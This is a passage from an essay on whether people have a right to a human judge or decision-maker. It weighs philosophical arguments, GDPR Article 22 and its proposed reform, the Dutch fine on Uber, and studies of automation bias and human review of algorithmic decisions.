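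Shany is more cautious in the white paper. By then the American government had abandoned the Blueprint, and Convention 108+ had still not come into force. He also points out that many of the new instruments do not work like human rights, because some are not binding and others let people give up the protection by consenting or allow legislatures wide exceptions. He still argues that only a new right to human decisions and human interaction would protect everything at stake. Since hardly anyone he consulted expected a global treaty, he recommends a non-binding bill of rights for AI. He is encouraged by the Universal Declaration, which led to the binding Covenants even though agreement looked very unlikely when work on it began during the Second World War.

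### A machine judge with no faults

Most of the moral claims on Shany's list concern problems that engineers or legislators might fix, such as arbitrary results, discrimination and the lack of a chance to take part. Dignity is the exception, but lawyers use the word loosely. Huq cites a 2011 survey that found five meanings of it in US Supreme Court justices' opinions, ranging from the status of an institution to a person's integrity. Someone who relies on dignity therefore has to say exactly what a machine would take away.

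Suppose the woman's appeal about her care allowance goes to a machine judge that makes as few mistakes about fact and law as the best human judge in the country. It gives equally good reasons, and these are the real basis for its decision. It lets her speak for as long as she likes, asks sensible questions about her sister's shifts, and has full power to depart from the rule in a hard case. No minister or supplier can interfere with it. It decides that 17 hours is correct. She can no longer complain about error, secrecy or a rigid rule, so the remaining question is whether anyone has still wronged her.

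One argument is that an automated system deals with data about a person rather than with the person. Shany mentions the objection that algorithms replace human beings with their "data shadows". In the white paper he adds that treating people according to the groups they resemble is often at odds with respecting each of them as unique, and that some people do not want to belong to the group. The argument seems to be that dignity requires the state to judge people as individuals, but automated systems judge them by what is usually true of similar people, so even a correct result reached this way is disrespectful. The idea has a basis in German constitutional law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court invalidated a power to shoot down hijacked aircraft because it treated the passengers as objects.

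Huq replies that everybody relies on generalisations, including good judges, and that a machine can also receive evidence about the individual. He thinks general evidence is acceptable for predictions but more problematic for findings about the past, and illustrates why with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. One person walks past and sees blue, while another is elsewhere and believes the screen is blue because it usually is. If the screen was not blue, there is reason to suspect the first person's eyesight, but the second was just unlucky, because only the first person's evidence depended on what was actually on the screen.

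Suppose that nine-tenths of the claimants with a certain pattern of payments have committed fraud, and a court convicts one of these claimants on that statistic alone. Huq sees the harm chiefly as a loss of deterrence, because people have no reason to stay honest if honesty makes no difference to the evidence. He regards deterrence as the state's concern and doubts that the individual can complain about it. That doubt seems too hasty, because an honest claimant convicted for what similar people did can object, on her own behalf, that nothing she did could have changed the evidence against her.

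She could make the same objection if a human magistrate had convicted her from the same table of figures. The profiling argument is therefore an objection to a method that both people and machines use. It gives the woman in the care appeal no grounds for complaint, because the machine judge there heard evidence about this particular sister and her night shifts.

### Someone who can answer back

The philosopher John Tasioulas, in "The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law" (2023), thinks that the debate about machine judges has concentrated too much on whether they would reach the right results. He is more interested in the process, and in three values in particular: explainability, *answerability* and reciprocity. Answerability means being someone who can be asked to justify a decision and be held responsible for it. An argument from it runs roughly as follows:

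1. When a court imposes a serious loss on someone, she is entitled to have whoever imposed it answer to her.
2. Answering takes more than supplying information. It means standing behind the decision, and deserving blame if it turns out to be indefensible.
3. A machine can supply information and even argue its case, but nobody can sensibly blame it or expect it to be ashamed.
4. So if only a machine has judged her, nobody answers to her for the judgment.

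This would apply to the machine judge in the care appeal, whose reasons are excellent but are not held by anyone. The woman can test every sentence and find it sound. But if she says, "You have left me alone from six in the evening, and you will have to live with that", she is talking to something that will not have to live with the decision. People who think an advanced system could one day be morally responsible will reject the third step. If they are right, the argument would hold only until such a system exists.

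A more immediate objection is that human judges don't answer for much either. In most countries a losing party cannot sue the judge, and judges do not write back to people who complain that a judgment was unjust. Jurors answer for even less, since their role ends with the trial and the law often forbids them to discuss the verdict. If answerability meant having to defend a decision afterwards to the person it hurt, few courts would provide it.

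A defender can say that a judge is accountable in other ways. She puts her name to the judgment and delivers it in public, often in front of the person who has lost. She may lose her office if she behaves badly enough. She also has to live with having made the decision. Jurors bear at least that last burden, which is perhaps part of why people accept a verdict without reasons. On this view, the requirement is fairly modest, namely that an identifiable human being has taken responsibility for the decision.

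It seems possible for a person to answer for a machine's decisions in a welfare agency. The head of the agency adopts the software, answers for its results and can change a decision that she cannot defend. This arrangement is much more awkward in a court. A minister who answered for the machine's judgments would have a reason to influence them, which judicial independence exists to prevent. A chief justice could answer for them instead, but unless she considered each case, she could only vouch for the system in general. If she did consider each case, a human would be judging it. Answerability therefore supports Satterthwaite's claim about courts better than it supports a right to a human decision everywhere.

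Shany notes that, in practice, a victim may find no particular person responsible when many companies and agencies have helped build and run a system that behaves unpredictably. This weakens her right to an effective remedy. A statute could solve part of the problem by making the state liable for all the machine's decisions. The state would then have to compensate her, but there might still be no person who had decided her case.

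Tasioulas thinks these values show only that replacing human judges with machines has drawbacks that would not show up in a comparison of results. He does not think they show that machines could never properly take over the role. If a machine could clear a ten-year backlog of small debt cases, the people waiting might reasonably accept those drawbacks.

### Changing places

The American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make a different case for human judgment, based on democratic equality, in "Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" (2019). They expect the usual defence, that people catch the machine's mistakes, to weaken as the machines improve. In a democracy nobody has a natural right to rule over anyone else, and those who judge others should be open to judgment under the same laws. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could be on trial next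 year. A machine cannot go to prison or lose its home care, so it judges from outside the community of people who live under the law. They would accept machines as judges once machines could also be defendants.

The argument does not require judges to share anyone's feelings, because an unsympathetic juror is as liable to prosecution as a kind one. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson hope that the possibility of changing places with the defendant will make people judge with some humility, but a juror without humility would still satisfy the condition.

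The requirement that judges be able to change places with the people they judge works well for juries, the main example given for it, but less well for many of the courts that matter most to human rights. A judge who is a citizen can send an asylum seeker back to a country to which the judge could never be deported. Adults who judge children will never be child defendants again. A tribunal member who hears an appeal over a care allowance could become disabled, but with a judicial salary and pension she may never need the allowance. The requirement is easy to meet and protects people very little if a remote possibility of changing places is enough, but immigration courts routinely fail it if judges must be exposed to the same treatment.

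The argument also depends on democracy, but the Covenant binds many states whose citizens have little say in making the law, including one-party states and some monarchies. People in those states have a right to a fair trial too. Role-reversal may explain why citizens of a democracy should want to be judged by one another, but it is a less convincing account of what "tribunal" means in the Covenant.

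So the woman may still have a complaint. No human has taken responsibility for leaving her with 17 hours, and nobody who might one day need the allowance has judged that 17 is enough. Reasonable people disagree about whether this wrongs her. A paralysed man who has waited two years for a human tribunal might gladly give up both kinds of human involvement to get a correct decision quickly.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

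Huq thinks that a right to a human decision lacks a secure foundation. His 2020 paper is mostly about statistical tools that sort large numbers of people in areas such as bail and welfare, and he thought such tools could not answer many of the questions that come up at trials. People choose the data and the goals for every such tool, so in a sense humans are always involved. He therefore takes the right to mean that a person must exercise judgment after the machine has classified somebody, and he considers four possible justifications for it.

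He starts with accuracy, which does little to support a right to a human judge because the tools often make fewer mistakes than officials. American constitutional law also requires only procedures that keep the overall risk of error acceptably low, not a correct result for everyone.

The second possible ground is the affected person's interest in taking part and offering reasons. Huq's example is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Huq accepts that the story is troubling but warns against building a general right on it, because officials who can overrule a machine also overrule it when it is right. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences increased sharply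 and almost doubled in some places. He also expects better-off people to appeal more readily, whether or not they deserve to win.

Huq argues that concern for dignity can favour a machine. A claimant who appears before an official has to describe her failings to a powerful stranger, who may be in a hurry and may dislike her, while a machine will not sneer at her. He mentions Woebot, an automated therapist that some users found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. He thinks many welfare recipients, who are used to stigma, might prefer a machine.

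His third ground is the character of the state's action, including the demand for reasons and for individual treatment. He answers that governments often act without giving reasons, and that the designers of a tool settle its reasons in advance. Finally, he considers how automation may affect society as a whole, by concentrating power in the state and large companies or by stopping the law from developing case by case. He takes these dangers seriously but doubts that individuals can prevent them by each asking for a human decision-maker.

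He suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, enforceable in court, in place of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. He leaves open how it should also satisfy the requirements of due process, privacy and equality.

Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision would have been useful in Arkansas, where the state's own officials did not understand the algorithm that cut disabled people's care. But it protects people as members of a population. Suppose that officials would wrongly refuse 600 of 10,000 housing claims and that a well-calibrated machine would wrongly refuse 300. Huq's right favours the machine, as it should. It offers little to the 300, because Huq is concerned with whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed, not whether it was wrong about her. Human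 rights law gives a remedy to the person whose rights the state has violated, and it would be strange to tell her instead that the machine's decisions were excellent overall. An agency could use the better machine and also correct its errors.

Huq's argument about dignity is effective against anyone who assumes that people always feel more respected by a human. It doesn't address Tasioulas's point about who takes responsibility for a decision, or Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's point about equality between citizens. A claimant might feel more comfortable with a machine and still have nobody who answers to her. Huq comes close to conceding this in a footnote on the legal philosopher T. R. S. Allan, who holds that the law's moral claim on citizens depends partly on treating them as responsible participants. Huq isn't sure he has a complete reply, and says only that he isn't persuaded that a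 state must involve each person in its deliberations to be legitimate.

### What people regard as fair

The Pakistani judges linked legitimacy to the belief that a human being has listened. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested beliefs of this kind in "Having Your Day in Robot Court" (2022). In two experiments, people read about legal proceedings and judged how fair they were. The proceedings varied in whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the party had a hearing, and whether people could understand how the decision was made.

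Participants rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge. But the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that people could follow, and in some circumstances participants saw the AI's court as no less fair than a human one. The gap had more to do with doubts about whether the AI would get the answer right and consider the case thoroughly than with doubts about whether it had let the party speak or understood the party's point of view.

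If that is right, the Supreme Court of Pakistan may have misjudged what the public wants from a judge. People in these experiments preferred a human mainly because they thought a human would do a better job, not because they wanted a fellow human to understand them, and they might change their minds if they learned that the machine did better. However, the participants had nothing at stake because they were reading about other people's cases. They also answered before most of the public had used a conversational AI system, so repeating the experiments today might or might not give the same result.

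Even a perfect survey could not establish whether there is a right to a human judge. Many people once saw nothing unfair in juries that excluded women, but the women still had a just complaint. Human rights protect people partly against what the majority finds acceptable, so a defendant does not lose a right to a human judge because most people would be happy with a machine, or gain one because most would be uneasy. Huq suggests that what seems dehumanising to us may seem sensible to our children, and it would be strange for a right to depend on how familiar the public is with a technology.

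Perceptions matter in law. A tribunal must appear impartial, but the test is what a reasonable observer who knows how the court works would think, not a first impression. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler also found that people are more willing to obey the law when they think officials have treated them fairly, though Huq notes that others have since challenged the evidence. Even if Tyler is right, this gives governments a reason to care how their courts look, and they could act on it by improving only the appearance.

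Suppose the tribunal tells the woman that a judge listened to the recording of her hearing and wrote the decision, when in fact the machine did both and the judge signed the result between meetings. She may well believe that a human listened and acted with conscience, and if a researcher asked her to rate the proceedings, she might give them the highest score.

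## What human review adds

A judge who signs a machine's ruling without considering it has not reviewed it. European legislators have tried for almost fifty years to require more than formal approval, and most existing rights to have a person review an automated decision come from their efforts.

### From 1978 to the GDPR

Under France's data-processing law of January 1978, a court assessing someone's conduct could not base its decision on an automated profile of that person at all. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. The law also entitled people to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

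The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended the milder of the two rules to all member states. Its Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. In its explanation of an earlier draft in 1992, the European Commission warned that decision-makers might trust a computer's output too much because it looks objective, and so give up their own responsibility. This excessive trust is now known as *automation bias*.

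Article 15 did little to prevent it, because the rule covered only solely automated decisions, and an official who trusts the computer too much still takes part in the decision. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 2014, when it held that a credit score was not an automated decision if somebody at the lender made the final choice. The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018, and the *SCHUFA* ruling later closed part of the gap by treating a score as a decision when the lender relies on it heavily.

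The Council of Europe revised its data-protection treaty in 2018. Article 9 of the revised treaty, Convention 108+, protects people from solely automated decisions that significantly affect them and are made without considering their views, unless a law with suitable safeguards authorises those decisions. It also lets people ask for the reasoning behind data processing when the results are applied to them.

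### Article 22 step by step

The overnight cut to the care allowance falls under Article 22 of the GDPR because it was a solely automated decision about a person and had a legal effect on her. Under guidance that the EU's regulators endorsed in 2018, organisations should not insert a person into the process just to escape the rule. For a decision not to count as solely automated, that person must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data.

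The article then permits such decisions in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. This minimum does not expressly cover decisions that a law authorises, for which the legislature chooses the safeguards. A welfare claimant may therefore have a right to human intervention only if a statute provides it, while a bank customer is guaranteed one. The woman with the care allowance has some extra protection because information about her disability is health data. For such data the agency needs either her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with safeguards. A benefits statute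 could probably meet that test.

Lawyers have argued over whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people must invoke. If people must invoke it, the agency may automate until somebody objects, which is little use to a woman who learned of the decision from a letter. Under a prohibition, the agency breaks the law as soon as it makes an automated decision outside the exceptions. Luca Tosoni defended the view that people must invoke the right in 2021. That view has support in the wording, a "right not to be subject", and in the article's place among rights that people have to exercise. But it would be odd to require explicit consent for something that was lawful until the person objected. In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice of the European Union read Article 22 as a prohibition that individuals do not have to invoke.

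In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite the article as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to data law separate from the AI Act amendments of summer 2026. The new text would state when organisations may automate decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It would also provide that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The second change is more important because humans can make decisions such as whether to lend money, as they did for centuries before banks had computers, so the contract exception would hardly ever apply on a strict reading of "necessary".

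The change may not survive. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the network of digital rights organisations EDRi, found that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop it. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* had described the proposal as weakening one of the GDPR's key safeguards. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents it as a simplification. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers the position on the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, and reports no change to Article 22. Parliament expects to agree its own position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the final negotiations can start only after that. In November, a coalition of opponents published an appeal, LDH's *Un an plus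 tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), asking legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification. The present Article 22 remains in force until the institutions agree.

### The fine on Uber

The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation, had already used Article 22. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) recounts that the LDH complained to the French data-protection authority in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000 over its automated decisions.

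The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber's software monitored drivers' driving and passenger ratings between 2018 and 2022. The software automatically suspended drivers' accounts if it flagged possible fraud or their ratings fell too low, and drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while they were locked out. The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. It also noted that Uber had since stopped these practices.

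Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives examples of what the software took for fraud, such as taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. In both cases, what the software recorded may have an innocent explanation that it could not record. A driver might have taken a longer route because the police had closed a road, for example, and a person who phoned him before suspending the account could have found that out in a minute.

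Uber disputes much of this. It told Sterling that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing the 126 it deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure may hurt its case, because a reviewer would have had to read only one file about every three days, and Uber can hardly have lacked the staff to decide those cases without software. The figure excludes temporary suspensions, though, and neither Uber nor the authority has published how many there were.

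The fine reflects Uber's size more than the number of drivers. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that it is about 1.85 per cent of the company's 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet ruled on the fine.

Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". On this strong reading of the claim about human decision-makers, a decision wrongs the person as soon as it takes effect without a human having looked at it. Article 22 is less demanding, because its exceptions let an organisation decide by machine and offer human review later. Outside those exceptions, an appeal procedure does not make the decision lawful. The timing of review also matters in practice, because a driver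 who gets his account back on Thursday has still lost Tuesday's fares.

Human review before a decision can still lack substance. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a separate case from drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the evidence beforehand. The judges decided that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, and treated the removals as automated decisions.

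Drivers also needed to know what the software had done before they could complain about it. A Swiss group, PersonalData.io, helped the French drivers request their data, and Sterling traces the Dutch investigation to those requests. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports a warning from the European Trade Union Institute that the Digital Omnibus would weaken workers' data rights. If access to data becomes harder, fewer cases like this will reach a regulator, even if Article 22 stays the same.

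### Britain's permission with safeguards

Britain has gone further than the Commission proposed. Its Articles 22A to 22D, which replaced Article 22, allow organisations to automate most significant decisions without relying on a contract, consent or a law that authorises the automation. Organisations still need an ordinary legal basis for using the data. Samiul Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that Article 22C has required safeguards since 5 February 2026. An organisation must tell people about the decision and let them give their side, challenge the outcome and get a human to intervene.

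A British regulator therefore could not object to the suspension of an Uber account merely because software had suspended it before a person looked. It would have to ask whether the driver had learned about the decision and had been able to get a person to reconsider it. The whole scheme follows the weak reading. It leaves the driver to notice the decision, understand that software made it and complain, while he is losing income.

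Article 22B keeps something close to the old restrictions for sensitive data, including health data. The care allowance would come under that rule, so a British agency would probably need a statute and a substantial public interest before it could automate the cut. The woman would be better off in one respect than under the EU rule, because the safeguards in Article 22C also cover decisions that a statute authorises. But Article 22D lets ministers specify in regulations what counts as meaningful human involvement. If they define it loosely, many decisions would fall outside the scheme, because someone whose case had involved a human even briefly could have no right to demand another.

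### To contest, to opt out, to exclude

*The right to human decision* distinguishes three rights that go by that name: to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, to opt out of AI decision-making in favour of a human, and to keep machines out of certain decisions. The European and British rules mostly provide the first, and the French rule for courts came close to the third. The differences matter because a person may need a human decision-maker to give reasons, recognise her suffering and take responsibility for the result.

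A reviewer can supply all of these when somebody contests a decision, but only late. Suppose an official reconsiders the care allowance after the letter has gone out. She can ask about the sister's bad back, restore the hours, and give her reasons, but she can't explain the original cut unless the agency explains the program to her. If she upholds the cut after considering it properly, she can answer for it from then on. But if she may only check that the program applied the rule, she adds nothing that running the program again would not. Meanwhile, the claimant has to manage on 17 hours unless the law suspends the cut, and claimants who never complain get no human attention.

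An opt-out can supply the same things from the start, if the person knows about it in time. The woman only reported a new address and did not know a decision was coming, so she would have needed to make a standing choice when she first claimed. An opt-out forces nobody to wait for an official, so the paralysed man who would rather have a quick and accurate answer from a machine can have it. But an agency could make the wait for a human so long that few people opt out, and a lender might suspect that applicants who ask for a human have something to hide. Someone who opts out may also get a less accurate decision than the machine would have made.

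Excluding machines protects people who would not know how to complain or opt out. It guarantees that a person made the decision and can be held responsible for it, but not that this person will give reasons or recognise the individual affected. Belgian jurors gave no reasons for convicting Richard Taxquet, and the judge in Belize who sentenced Patrick Reyes to death was not allowed to weigh his circumstances. Excluding machines therefore makes most sense in court, where a minister cannot answer for judgments without threatening the judges' independence. In a benefits office, it would mean delays and perhaps more errors for everyone, including people who would gladly do without a person answerable for the decision.

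All three forms also require somebody to distinguish a human decision from a machine's. *The right to human decision* warns that this will become harder as people and AI systems decide together. An official may believe she made up her own mind after reading a file that the system had summarised, ranked and marked as "low priority". Whether her review adds anything depends on what she does when the system is wrong, and researchers have tested how people respond to such errors.

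### Reviewers who agree too readily

In an experiment on automation bias by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that the researchers attributed to an AI system. The suggestion was deliberately wrong for 12 of the images. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better when it was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

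People in these studies might have followed a colleague's bad advice as readily as a machine's. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested this in three experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands. Participants received the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others from a human expert. Those who believed it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it. In the second experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, whatever the advice's source. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and did not find this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal may have made the officials more careful. Together, the studies suggest that the problem is more a general readiness to follow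 advice than a special trust in computers, and that officials can learn to resist it.

Figures from public agencies often look worse. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, attributed this partly to lack of time, fear of superiors and faith in the system's objectivity. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how much danger a victim of domestic violence is in. According to a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, officers kept the automatic score in about 95 per cent of cases.

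Neither figure proves automation bias, because people should usually agree with a system that is usually right. But it is hard to believe that a questionnaire was wrong about fewer than one in a hundred Polish jobseekers.

### Reviewers who make things worse

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on tools that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear. Judges often override these tools, which have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little evidence about when overriding a score improves the decision.

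In their simple model, the tool predicts from recorded facts, such as age and previous convictions. The judge has those facts and others that nobody entered, such as signs of remorse. But the judge also reacts to things that predict little or nothing, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. A judge who reviews the tool's prediction improves on it if the extra information helps accuracy more than those reactions harm it.

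Human review can make decisions less accurate overall. Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 900 right. A reviewer then checks them all, corrects 40 per cent of the mistakes, and wrongly reverses one correct result in fifteen. The reviewer has fixed 40 decisions and spoiled 60, so only 880 are now right.

| | Mistakes corrected | Correct results reversed | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
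| Software alone | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Reviewer checks all 1,000 claims | 40 of 100 | 60 of 900 | 880 |
| Reviewer checks only the 140 people who complain | 20 of 50 | 6 of 90 | 914 |

In the second row, the reviewer has left twenty more people with a wrong result than the software did. If *e* is the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *w* the share of correct results she reverses, she improves accuracy only if *c* × *e* is greater than *w* × (1 − *e*). Here she would have to reverse fewer than 40 of the 900 correct results. She has to be more careful when the software is more accurate. If it were right 98 per cent of the time and she caught the same share of errors, she would have to reverse fewer than about one correct result in 120.

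The last row assumes that half the people with wrong results complain, but only a tenth of those with correct results do. The same reviewer now does some good, because more than a third of the files she reviews contain a mistake. This supports letting people contest decisions instead of having officials check every one. But the other fifty people with wrong results don't complain, so nobody reviews their files.

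Human review can make decisions worse. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most chose no better than at random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, which suggests that some judges use information it lacks. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI on their own, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

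The results are mixed. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers showed a judge risk scores in only a random selection of cases. Seeing the scores did not make the judge's bail decisions noticeably more accurate, but following the scores alone would have made them less accurate. The tools in this field are not very good, which leaves judges room to improve on them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which six tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This measure is the chance that a tool rates a randomly chosen person who reoffends, or fails to appear, as riskier than one who doesn't.

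In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault and they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to disagree. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. In another study of the same office, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that if the algorithm alone had made the decisions, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for reports about Black children than for reports about white children. The gap was 9 points when staff made the decisions.

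A reviewer helps most when she has relevant information that the machine lacks. That information is missing in the care allowance case, where a short telephone call would reveal the sister's bad back. A reviewer who has only the program's inputs and its answer of 17 hours can check the sum, which was already correct.

### Better conditions, and a duty to inquire

People who defend human review reply that most of these failures come from how agencies set up the review. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) had 199 people make decisions about food with help from a simulated AI. Some had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, or had to wait for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who were shown the suggestion and an explanation immediately, though they liked these designs less. An agency could similarly hide the program's figure until the official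 has written down her own.

A benefits office could also check whether its reviewers notice mistakes by giving them invented files with known errors, much as airports project images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags to see whether screeners are paying attention. Above all, reviewers must not face a greater burden for disagreeing with the AI than for agreeing with it, as they would under Nevada's plan to investigate every case in which a referee departs from the AI's draft.

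Ben Green, an American researcher who examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022, doubts that adjustments of this kind are enough. He found that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that a nominal human check can make a flawed system look acceptable. He argues that an agency should first justify using the algorithm at all, then show that the proposed oversight works before relying on it. That seems right, because an agency that has never measured how often its reviewers catch errors has no grounds for telling claimants that review protects them.

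Samiul Huq (not Aziz Huq, who defends a right to a well-calibrated machine) thinks English law already contains a duty of roughly this kind. The British safeguards for automated decisions do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influences the result. Even then, the common law requires a public authority to take reasonable steps to find out what it needs to know. Lawyers call this the *Tameside* duty, after a 1976 case.

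A newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped a plan to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. The minister for education thought there was too little time to select pupils, particularly since teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered the council to carry out the plan. Lord Diplock examined whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. He concluded that the minister had not informed himself properly.

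Samiul Huq argues that when officials rely on AI, reasonable inquiry must cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How far the inquiry must go depends on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the system. Individual caseworkers can't be expected to audit software, but the duty belongs to the authority, which can commission tests and tell its staff where the system tends to fail. In Arkansas, officials admitted that they did not understand the program that cut disabled people's care. An authority under such a duty would have had great difficulty defending itself after that admission.

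The duty is weak because the courts demand little. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury King Richard III, the judges held that what to look into is mainly the authority's decision. A court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law, therefore suggests stricter review where AI puts fundamental rights at risk. Samiul Huq thinks the existing test is flexible enough, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more irrational it is to not know whether the system works. He may be right in principle, but a claimant would first have to find out that the authority had used the system and had never tested it, and a letter signed by an official is unlikely to mention either.

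Suppose the care agency is British and an official confirms the program's figure of 17 hours. Even if the agency had tested the program thoroughly and found it reliable, it would still have to inquire into the facts of the case. The right question is whether the sister can realistically provide eleven hours of care, but the agency knows only that she lives at the address. Similarly, the minister in *Tameside* knew that the teachers were threatening not to help but had not found out whether the council could manage without them.
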